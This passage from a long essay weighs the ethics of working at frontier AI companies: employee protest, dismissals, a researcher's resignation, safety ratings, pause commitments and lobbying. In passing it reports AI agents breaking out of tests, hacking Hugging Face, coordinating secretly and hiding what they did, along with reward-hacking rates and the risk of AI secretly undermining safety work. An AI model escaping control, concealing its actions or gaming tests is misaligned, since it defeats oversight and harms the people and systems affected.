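If the chance without pressure were only 10%, the share would be seven-eighths. The gag clauses are probably closer to the second example, because companies had little reason to drop them while they were secret. The state bills may be closer to the first, because companies had several reasons to support them. The cancelled donation is probably in between, because staff had openly criticised that particular group, but a political donation can also become embarrassing for other reasons.

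Staff pressure can also work against the employees who apply it. A source close to the Trump administration told Axios that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it was no longer leading on policy, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. If officials stop listening to a company because its employees keep getting it to change its positions, it may be less able to obtain the regulation those employees want. Employees who think the company's lobbying did more harm than good may still welcome its loss of influence.

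### The case for pushing harder

In November 2026 Rob Wiblin argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that efforts to hold companies to account have worked remarkably well, given how modest they have been. He wants employees to object loudly, and sometimes to resign and speak out, and journalists and experts to expose bad behaviour. He thinks this works partly because many people at these companies want to do the right thing, and partly because executives fear that disillusioned staff will leave and that others won't replace them. He also thinks events are moving so quickly that there may be no time to wait for a new law.

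80,000 Hours was less hopeful about complaints and resignations in its guide to jobs at frontier AI companies. Both views could be right if most protests fail but the successful ones are important enough to make up for the failures.

One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been quietly showing to legislators. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a particular federal court that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work. An order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin doubts that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. He can see why Anthropic doesn't want to give the Trump administration more discretion,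 given how hostile some officials have been to the company. But he thinks Anthropic could have let state attorneys general go to the same court.

People fiercely criticised the leaked draft online. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought Anthropic's first explanations made things worse but Amodei's later response was better. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state powers. Wiblin says Anthropic has offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them halt a model's training or release.

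Anthropic almost certainly wouldn't have made this offer without the criticism, since it had been showing people the earlier text. But most of the visible criticism came from outside the company, so this is better evidence that leaks and public anger work than that staff protests do. The concession also left out the power Wiblin considers most important, so he asks Anthropic's employees to keep pushing. He thinks its policy team will probably give way if they do.

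### Where companies draw the line

Companies don't always give in to their staff. Google gave up a Pentagon contract after a staff petition in 2018 but has since signed a new one. When OpenAI's staff raised concerns about its military contracts, Altman told them it was not for them to judge whether particular American military operations were good or bad. Kokotajlo says OpenAI's leaders were very good at listening to everybody, agreeing with them and then doing nothing.

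On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly shared it with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns, and later mentioned a further breach of trust without describing it. The three believe OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outsiders who have discussed the case believe them. Wiblin finds it suspicious that OpenAI gave each researcher a different reason in simultaneous meetings. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter.

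One observer whom Mowshowitz quotes says the three were central to "Pacing the Frontier" and to the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. They had also been trying to get companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check what a system is planning. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about this method. If the observer is right, three well-placed employees can contribute a great deal to safety, but their company can end that contribution in an afternoon. Whether anyone at OpenAI continues their projects would help show how replaceable they were.

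Mowshowitz expects the dismissals to make other employees more cautious about speaking. That would be a serious loss even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, because colleagues cannot easily tell which of their actions led to the dismissals. Weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests that staff could protect themselves by organising. American law already protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. Some safety demands, such as whistleblower protection or more staff for a safety team, are also about working conditions. An employee who strikes over anything else loses that protection, but the post argues that being hard to replace protects her better than the law does,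 because a company can hardly risk losing dozens of top researchers at once. Employees of different companies could also agree to refuse the same dangerous project, with less risk of breaking competition law than if their executives made the agreement.

OpenAI's dismissal of three people doesn't refute this, because three is far fewer than dozens, but it does show that employees who speak out before organising can be dismissed. The plan also assumes that the most valuable researchers are worried enough to strike. If mainly safety researchers join, a reckless company might welcome the strike.

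### What nobody sees

Resignations make news, but an engineer who talks her manager out of a dangerous experiment usually tells nobody. Suppose that in one year 1,000 employees each object privately to a decision and 5% succeed, while 20 resign in public and 25% succeed. The private objections have changed 50 decisions and the resignations five. A newspaper reader will hear about the five and may conclude that staying achieves nothing. Each resignation in this example is more likely to succeed than a private objection, so an employee who wanted to change one decision might do better to resign, but she would give up the chance to object privately every month.

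The bias can also go the other way. People who resign quietly don't make news either, and their employers may replace them with people who worry less. Objections that fail are as hard to see from outside as those that succeed. People inside a company may also overestimate their influence, since executives have good reason to make valued staff feel heard. Most of the evidence that employees changed OpenAI's politics comes from those employees.

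New York Magazine's interviews have a similar limitation, because all eight people had left. If they had persuaded their companies to change, most would presumably still work there. Their accounts are good evidence of how persuasion can fail, but not of how often it does. Interviewing only people who stayed would have the opposite problem, since many of them have to believe their work is useful to justify continuing it.

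Kokotajlo calls the usual argument for staying a kind of "moral debt". Employees do work they consider dangerous to help the company gain power now, and promise to use that power for good later. The time to do so never seems to come, because there is always another competitor. His criticism is fair to people who can't say what they expect to achieve or by when, but less fair to Robinson, whose reports appeared with each release, or to a researcher who regularly publishes what she learns about dangerous behaviour.

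Historians have read the correspondence between the officials who held Szilard's petition, so they can say with some confidence that it failed. AI companies keep most of the equivalent records private. If they published the safety objections staff raised before each release and what managers did about them, outsiders could begin to compare what employees changed by staying with what they changed by leaving.

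## The argument that the employer does not change the verdict

An employee who dislikes how her company handles the danger can move to a rival instead of leaving the industry. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because he thought Anthropic took safety more seriously. About four months later he resigned from Anthropic too, writing that neither company was acting responsibly.

Someone who thinks such a move makes little difference to the ethics of the work can argue as follows:

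1. The danger comes from the technology and from the race to build it, and every frontier AI company is part of both.
2. Progress at one company soon spreads to the others, so an engineer adds to the danger wherever she works.
3. No company has an adequate plan for aligning superintelligence.
4. No company has the consent of the people it puts at risk.
5. So whatever makes the work wrong at one company, or excuses it, is present at all of them.

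Coxon and several researchers who stayed at Anthropic accept most of the premises, though none of them draws the conclusion in quite this form.

### A researcher who tried two companies

Coxon, a British mathematician who resigned at 27, had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he joined OpenAI in 2023 through a programme for researchers new to AI and specialised in pretraining. A friend tried to talk him out of this work, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world. Coxon carried on, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one ever became necessary. A former colleague remembers him as a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety.

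Jacob Coxon kept doing pretraining at Anthropic. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he switched to safety research only a week before he resigned, and the switch didn't relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reprints the thread in which Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he said, understand the stakes but race to get there first despite the risk, because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He called this a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, its staff messaging service.

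The Standard's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he considers Anthropic's efforts genuine. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners or skip oversight steps. He thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervene or the companies slow down together.

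Anthropic employees had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares, so Coxon gave up all of his by leaving after four. He still held shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning. In November he pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. His financial interests therefore don't easily explain his criticism of both companies.

Two senior colleagues agreed with much of the thread and stayed. Evan Hubinger replied that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he also said in his reply that he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help, and that this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

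Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, replied in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the situation as a trap. Coxon and Hubinger accept the same facts, but only Hubinger thinks he still has good enough reason to stay. Their employer can't explain the disagreement, because they had the same one. Their jobs might explain some of it, since Hubinger and Marks work on making models safer, whereas Coxon had spent nearly all of his three years making them more capable.

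Coxon's comparison of the two companies is valuable because he did much the same job at both. But he is one person, and four months is a short time to judge a company. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds his account of the thinking at both companies plausible (quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*).

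Coxon also condemned the companies without condemning every job in them. In his thread, he asked whether other researchers should put their heads down or "call for different conditions", but he didn't tell them to resign. An employee can call for different conditions without leaving.

### The race

Insiders at different companies describe the race in similar terms. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Marks wrote that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible competitors. According to TVN24's Polish-language account, *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje. "Zaistnieje ryzyko, że wszyscy możemy wyginąć"*, Coxon told CNN that people in the industry would like an international body to enforce a reasonable pace but fear that others would go faster and less safely.

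According to the Greek news site Insider.gr, those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. The statement warned that competitive pressure makes it hard for a company to slow down alone.

A company has an interest in blaming the race for its own actions, so this testimony is weaker than it looks. Coxon himself said that Anthropic's staff sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China. If a company overestimates how determined its rivals are, it is partly responsible for the race it blames.

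The models' behavior is better evidence. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into real companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed its fourth such incident in the week Coxon resigned. Despite its reputation for caution, it had the same kind of failure that made OpenAI notorious in July.

Evidence that every company has a problem doesn't show that each has it to the same degree. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists earlier researchers who left Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over similar fears, but Nolan notes that most of this criticism had been aimed at OpenAI.

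### How quickly rivals catch up

By November 2026 the leading companies' best models were very close in performance. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index. Going by the gaps Mowshowitz gives, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on it, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61. Fable 5.2 and Astra tied on another index. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were much further behind.

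These scores compare the companies at one moment, so they don't show how long a lead lasts. The history of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, is a better guide to that. Coxon tried an early one on a crossword at OpenAI in late 2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that performed about as well in DeepSeek's own tests, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Anthropic released one the next month. Rivals caught up within about five months of the public release, but more than a year after OpenAI's staff had begun using the method.

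Employees also bring ideas from one company to another. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026. He had left OpenAI about two years earlier, so some of what he knew was out of date. Coxon came directly from OpenAI at about the same time to do the same kind of work. Employees are not allowed to take secrets with them, but they are unlikely to forget which approaches failed.

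Companies can also make similar progress without learning from each other. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither could have copied the other's result that quickly. They probably reached the same result at about the same time because they had similar methods, computers and staff.

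If companies merely progress in parallel, it can matter a great deal whether the engineer joins the leader or a straggler. Suppose she discovers a method that would save any company ten days. If she works for the leader, superintelligence arrives ten days earlier. If she works for a company a year behind, it arrives earlier only if the leader learns the method too. If the chance of that is 90%, she brings superintelligence forward by nine days on average, but if it is 10%, by only one. So the second premise supports the conclusion only if companies learn from each other.

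### Plans for superintelligence

Hubinger was speaking only about Anthropic when he said it had no plan. Carlsmith thinks no company or other actor has a plan that would reduce the risk to a level a prudent and well-coordinated civilisation would accept.

Carlsmith spent much of a year working out the most promising plan he could find, and became more pessimistic as he worked. One difficulty is that engineers usually make things safe by studying failures, and nobody would be left to study one that killed everyone. If researchers rely on AI systems to do the safety work, those systems might secretly undermine it. Carlsmith believes every company on course to build superintelligence is making this kind of bet, "or something worse".

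There is less direct evidence about other companies. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to the Free Press Journal. He presumably doesn't think OpenAI has an adequate plan, but he is one employee and may be wrong about what the company can do. In November, Mowshowitz used the heading "There Is No Plan" in his newsletter and invited any company with a better plan to tell him about it.

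Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic answer in part that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time, so safety may improve along with capability. Nolan points out that a more powerful model can also do more damage when it does fail. If a new model fails half as often but each failure does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is five times as great.

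An engineer might also reply that she doesn't need a plan for superintelligence because she isn't building it yet. Hubinger and Coxon both think current models pose little or no risk of extinction. But if companies use each model to help build the next, her work on a fairly safe model may speed up a dangerous one.

The premise is therefore well supported for Anthropic and plausible for its rivals. But even if no company has an adequate plan, one company's superintelligence could be more dangerous than another's, just as two ferries can both fail a safety inspection even though one is much more likely to sink.

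### Which excuses every company can use

No company has asked the people it endangers for their consent. Coxon told Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal that it was "kind of insane" for such work to happen on engineers' laptops in San Francisco instead of in a desert bunker, as in the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project also went ahead without the public's consent, but it was at least accountable to an elected government.

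The argument also requires the excuses to be the same at every company, and several of them are. A new cancer drug saves the same number of people whether it is discovered with Google's model or OpenAI's. An engineer makes little difference at any company if the runner-up for the job is equally good. And as long as at least two companies are determined to continue, every company can truthfully say that somebody else would build superintelligence if it stopped.

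But the excuse Marks reports, that competitors are less responsible, can't be true of every company. Staff at the least responsible company are mistaken if they use it. Coxon attributes a stronger belief to Anthropic, that nobody else will act responsibly, and at most one company can be right about that. Whether these excuses are true depends on how companies compare, so the employer could change the verdict.

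### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of the employer-independence claim is that the verdict on a given job is the same whichever company offers it. The best support for this is the idea in the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, no builder could be responsible enough to make the work safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) calls Yudkowsky one of the people who have long tried to raise the alarm.

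Even so, a single exception refutes the strong version of the argument, which says that the employer never changes the verdict. One company might fake its safety tests, and another might give up on superintelligence and make small models that read X-rays. An engineer's job would seem worse at the first company, and better at the second, than elsewhere.

The moderate version holds that the most important reasons for and against the work are common to all frontier AI companies and usually settle whether a job is permissible. Most people would understand the employer-independence claim this way. It allows for occasional exceptions, but frequent ones would refute it.

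The weak version of the argument is that anyone who works on the technology has to justify doing so, whether she joins the most careful company or the most reckless one. This is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether she has a much better justification at the careful company. People can easily defend the weak version and then talk as if they had established the strong one, that the employer does not change the verdict.

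Noahpinion reports that Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone working on it. The ban would apply equally to every company, but that would not settle whether the employer changes the ethics, just as speed limits apply equally to good and bad drivers without showing that they drive equally well.

Carlsmith accepts the weak version. He writes that he does not think Anthropic is "at all immune" from the race and the other incentives that could lead a company to develop AI in a catastrophically dangerous way. He also accepts much of the case for the moderate version, since he thinks a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence given what people know today.

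He does see differences between the companies, though. He feels more comfortable working at Anthropic than he would at some of its competitors, because he prefers its attitude to safety and it fits his values better. But he can be less comfortable with a company without thinking it wrong to work there, and he defends some safety researchers at institutions he considers more harmful than Anthropic. His position is compatible with the moderate version, but he never commits to it.

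He also says that the most careful company might not be the best place for a safety researcher. So many safety researchers already work at Anthropic that another might add more at a non-profit, in government or at another AI company. Researchers at Anthropic may also come to think alike, or be less willing to criticise the company. He still decided that his own work on Claude's character was worth more at Anthropic.

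The verdict on a job can also change while the employer stays the same. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. An engineer who was right to join might therefore later be wrong to stay.

### Adding up the results

Someone who judges a job by its results can use a simple formula:

net effect = safety gained − (cost per day of haste × days gained) + effect of strengthening this company against rivals

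Each part is a change in the chance of a good outcome, measured in chances per million. "Days gained" is how much sooner her work makes superintelligence arrive. If a year's delay again raises that chance by two percentage points, each day gained lowers it by about 55 in a million. The last part is positive if the world is safer when her company beats its rivals, and negative if it is more dangerous.

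| Part of the formula | How much it varies by employer |
|---|---|
| Safety gained | Somewhat, because companies differ in the models they can offer her and in whether they use what she finds |
| Cost per day of haste | Hardly at all, because everybody loses the same day |
| Days gained | Less if progress spreads quickly, more if it doesn't |
| Effect of strengthening the company | A lot, and it can be positive at one company and negative at another |

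Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% if company A builds superintelligence first and 15% if its rival B does. Suppose also that A's 5,000 employees together raise its chance of beating B by 30 percentage points. The average employee then raises that chance by 0.006 points. Multiplied by the five-point difference in risk, this lowers the risk of extinction by three in a million. An average employee at B raises the risk by the same amount.

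An engineer who trains larger models might bring superintelligence forward by a fifth of a day, which costs 11 in a million. An alignment researcher might contribute five in a million to safety and bring superintelligence forward by about a quarter of an hour, which costs 0.5. The results, in chances per million, are:

| Job | Safety gained | Cost of haste | Net effect at A | Net effect at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
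| Training larger models | 0 | 11 | −8 | −14 |
| Alignment research | 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Both people would have a better effect at A, but the engineer does net harm at either company and the researcher does net good at either, as the moderate version predicts. The choice of company determines whether a job does good or harm only if the effect of strengthening the company is larger than the difference between the safety gained and the harm from haste.

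For the engineer, that would require B to be about 18 percentage points more dangerous than A, for example 28% against 10%. Being exceptionally good at her job wouldn't reduce the required gap, because if she did four times as much to help A win, she would probably also bring superintelligence forward by four times as much. If rivals copied enough of her work to halve the advantage it gave A, the gap would have to be about 37 points.

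The researcher's result is easier to overturn. If she strengthened B as much as its average employee does, and B were more than 7.5 points more dangerous than A, her work would do more harm than good at B but would still do good at A.

The engineer's result also depends heavily on the value of delay. If a year's delay would add only 0.2 points, the harm from her haste falls from 11 in a million to about one in a million. The original five-point gap between the companies is then more than enough to make her work beneficial at A and harmful at B. Nobody has measured the value of a year's delay or the difference in risk between companies, so a person who judges by results can't assume the employer is unimportant.

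### Consent or results

The employer matters much less to someone who thinks the work is wrong because nobody agreed to the risk. On this view, a safer company has no more right to impose the risk than a more dangerous one. If company A halved its risk from 10% to 5%, it would still be exposing people to a risk they never agreed to, and that risk would still be 500 times the usual upper limit of one in 10,000.

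On this view, an engineer who trains larger models wrongs people whichever frontier AI company employs her, unless she has a special justification. Moving to alignment research might change that verdict.

The employer can matter again if the constraint can be overridden when enough is at stake. An engineer at company A could argue that she has to help it win because a victory for company B would be a greater disaster. She would then have to estimate how much safer A is and how much difference her work makes, as a consequentialist would. Even if her argument succeeds, employees of the most dangerous company cannot use it, because their company's victory would not prevent a worse one.

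## The argument that the employer does change the verdict

Suppose somebody will build superintelligence whatever our engineer does. She may still be able to affect who builds it first. If one company would test the system for a year before using it and another would use it the day it was finished, helping the first company win could save everyone's life. The same work could then be permissible at the first company and terrible at the second.

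A company can take this kind of care only if it is ahead. With a year's lead, it can test for up to a year without losing the race, but with a two-week lead it can test for only two weeks. An engineer who lengthens a careful company's lead therefore gives it more time for safety work, whereas a reckless company would use the same lead to make money. In November 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google performed so similarly that none of the three seemed to have much time to spare. A company would first have to build a lead, and trying to do so would make its rivals hurry.

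### The world with and without Anthropic

Carlsmith believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, partly because of a thought experiment. He imagines today's AI industry with and without Anthropic, and he feels worse about the version without it because he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to study alarming behaviour in its models, publish what it finds and support good regulation.

As an invented example, suppose three companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the risk of extinction is 10% if Anthropic does and 15% if either of the others does. The overall risk is then 13.3%. Without Anthropic it would be 15%, so Anthropic's existence lowers it by 1.7 percentage points. But a third competitor also speeds up the race. If each year of delay lowers the risk by two points, Anthropic does more harm than good if it has brought superintelligence forward by more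 than ten months.

Carlsmith warns that the thought experiment can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in a world without Anthropic. Many of the field's safety researchers work there. If some of them had instead lowered the risk at the other two companies from 15% to 14%, Anthropic's contribution would shrink to 0.7 points, and a four-month speed-up would cancel it.

These figures also leave out Anthropic's influence on its rivals. After Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety policies, which could make the world safer even if one of them wins the race. However, Anthropic's influence may have weakened as the policies did.

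### What every founder has said

In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI because they doubted it was developing AI safely, and founded Anthropic in 2021. The two companies have been "neck-and-neck competitors" since 2023, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In 2023 Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI and promised safer AI.

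The founders may all have been sincere, but at most one of these companies can be the most responsible. Each new company also gave the others another rival to fear. Amodei helped start the competition he later wanted to win safely. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he argued at OpenAI for making the language model GPT-3 as large as possible, using all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer. At the time, researchers considered a model large if it was trained on a few dozen chips.

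Defenders of Anthropic can answer that the race would have happened without it. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2026, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down on their own. But he also asks how long it would be before a company came along that saw no need to slow down, and suggests Meta, DeepSeek or Musk's company (NDTV, *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, 2026). He concludes that the United States and China will have to coordinate.

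The history of new entrants also counts more against founders than against recruits. If our engineer declines a job at Anthropic, the company will still exist. Someone could consistently think that founding it was a mistake but that, now it exists, the world is safer if it beats its rivals. A recruit to the next company that promises to be more careful than the rest can't use this defence, because she is helping to add a competitor.

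### What independent ratings show

Whether the choice of employer matters depends on how different the companies are. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The table shows some of the grades from July 2026, on the American scale from A to F.

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
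|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |

Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six categories, which gives some support for calling it the most careful. But in existential safety, the category closest to our question, Anthropic and OpenAI got the same poor grade, and the reviewers called the whole industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". The larger gap is between the three leaders and companies such as xAI, so an engineer choosing between Anthropic and xAI has much more reason to think the employer matters than one choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI.

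The grades measure what companies do and disclose, not how likely they are to cause human extinction. The evidence was mostly public, supplemented by a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some of their low grades may therefore reflect their failure to respond rather than recklessness. Mistral, which came last, said the framework didn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

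Tests of the models themselves produce a different ranking. In December 2026 the safety start-up Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But two other Google models were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads (iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

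Outsiders can therefore measure some differences between employers, and some of those differences are enormous. But a model that rarely cheats on today's tasks could still be dangerous when it is far more capable. Google's results also show that a company can do very well on one test and very badly on another, so a single score isn't enough to judge an employer.

### Readiness to stop

Employers would differ most importantly in their willingness to stop when a system looked dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached certain limits. Anthropic did so in its February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A recruit who chose Anthropic mainly for its promise to pause lost that reason, though the company's safety research and openness may still be better than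 its rivals'.

The incidents of 2026 tested the companies' caution in practice. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. According to NDTV, investigators found that they belonged to a group of roughly 1,200 agents that had coordinated secretly, and that many had tried to hide what they had done. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents of its own.

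Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, it said it would pause training of its most capable models. It reportedly also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 19 November both companies had new flagship models on the market, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter. These pauses are good evidence that either company will stop for a few weeks to fix a problem, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year while a rival carried on.

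A promise is more convincing when a company has lost something by keeping it. Anthropic restricts the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February the Trump administration banned it from Pentagon contracts, after what NDTV's report on the index describes as disagreements over AI safety. This suggests that Anthropic will sometimes lose an important customer rather than give way. But it could lose the Pentagon's business and remain a leading AI developer, so the episode doesn't show that it would give up that position.

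### What a pause would cost

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, says the company also promised in its 2023 policy to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. He says later versions left this out and that Anthropic did not announce the change. The company's finances became much more public when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. In the third quarter it took in $17 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million. At that rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. Anthropic's revenue has to grow enormously for it to meet them, and it presumably expects new models to bring in much of the increase.

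Anthropic could probably afford a shorter pause. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, and share sales around the listing raised another $107 billion, a small part of which went to the founders. Only $70 billion of the commitments fall due within a year. The company could also keep selling its existing models while it stopped training new ones. In June the American government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and its revenue still rose by 47% in the next quarter.

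New shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to race. The founders control 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. But Samin doubts that the trust has much power, because the agreement with investors is secret and might prevent the directors the trust appoints from dismissing the chief executive.

The founders and staff also own shares. The founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and the listing made thousands of people, including administrative staff, millionaires on paper (*Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026)). A decision that cut the share price by 10% would cost the founders about $15 billion. Carlsmith accepted this conflict of interest when he joined, partly to give money away and partly for his own security, and said he might change his mind. One colleague thinks his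 shares affect his judgement far less than his friendships and status at the company do. That may be true, but friendships and status also give him reasons to agree with his employer.

Google could stop more easily than Anthropic because it has an enormous advertising business to fall back on. But it has weakened its promises too, so competition can evidently push a company to continue even when it doesn't need the money.

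### Whether Anthropic deserves trust

An engineer who helps a careful company win is trusting its leaders with a great deal of power. In a 2025 post, Samin argued that Anthropic's leaders haven't earned that trust. He wrote that Amodei had given early investors and recruits the impression that Anthropic would build strong models for safety research but would not push the frontier forward by releasing them first. At least two investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, took this as a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said pushed the boundaries of what AI could do.

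Some Anthropic employees replied that this had never been an explicit commitment, only a priority at the time. Samin quotes an observer who thinks that even an honest misunderstanding would be serious, because Amodei was raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

Samin makes a similar complaint about the secret agreements that stopped some former employees from criticising Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company was removing these terms and would not enforce them. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. But Neel Nanda said the agreement he signed had explicitly forbidden him to discuss it.

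Samin's main example on regulation is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked the state to limit lawsuits to cases where a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, arguing that AI safety was too new for governments to know which precautions to require. Samin says Anthropic got most of the amendments it wanted but still did not formally support the bill.

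He argues that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning from experience, they would sometimes change their minds in favour of more caution. In his view, they nearly always move towards competing harder. The change to the scaling policy, which came after he wrote, fits this pattern well.

Other evidence doesn't fit it. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic angered White House officials in 2025 by lobbying members of Congress against a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI. Amodei also opposed the plan in public, calling a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" (Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*). In September 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down, which is close to what Samin had accused the company of failing to say.

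Samin thinks other frontier AI companies are even worse. His evidence therefore weakens, but doesn't refute, the claim that the world is better off if Anthropic wins than if one of them does. If Anthropic's leaders break inconvenient promises, its system might be almost as dangerous as a rival's by the time it matters, and an engineer who helped it win would have achieved very little.

### The draft federal bill

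The draft law that Anthropic showed legislators in 2026 is a recent test of the company's intentions. Wiblin objected mainly that it would make a dangerous company very hard to stop. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*). Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings.

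The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong federal law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied to critics that the company had always wanted a federal standard stronger than the states could achieve separately. He said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard.

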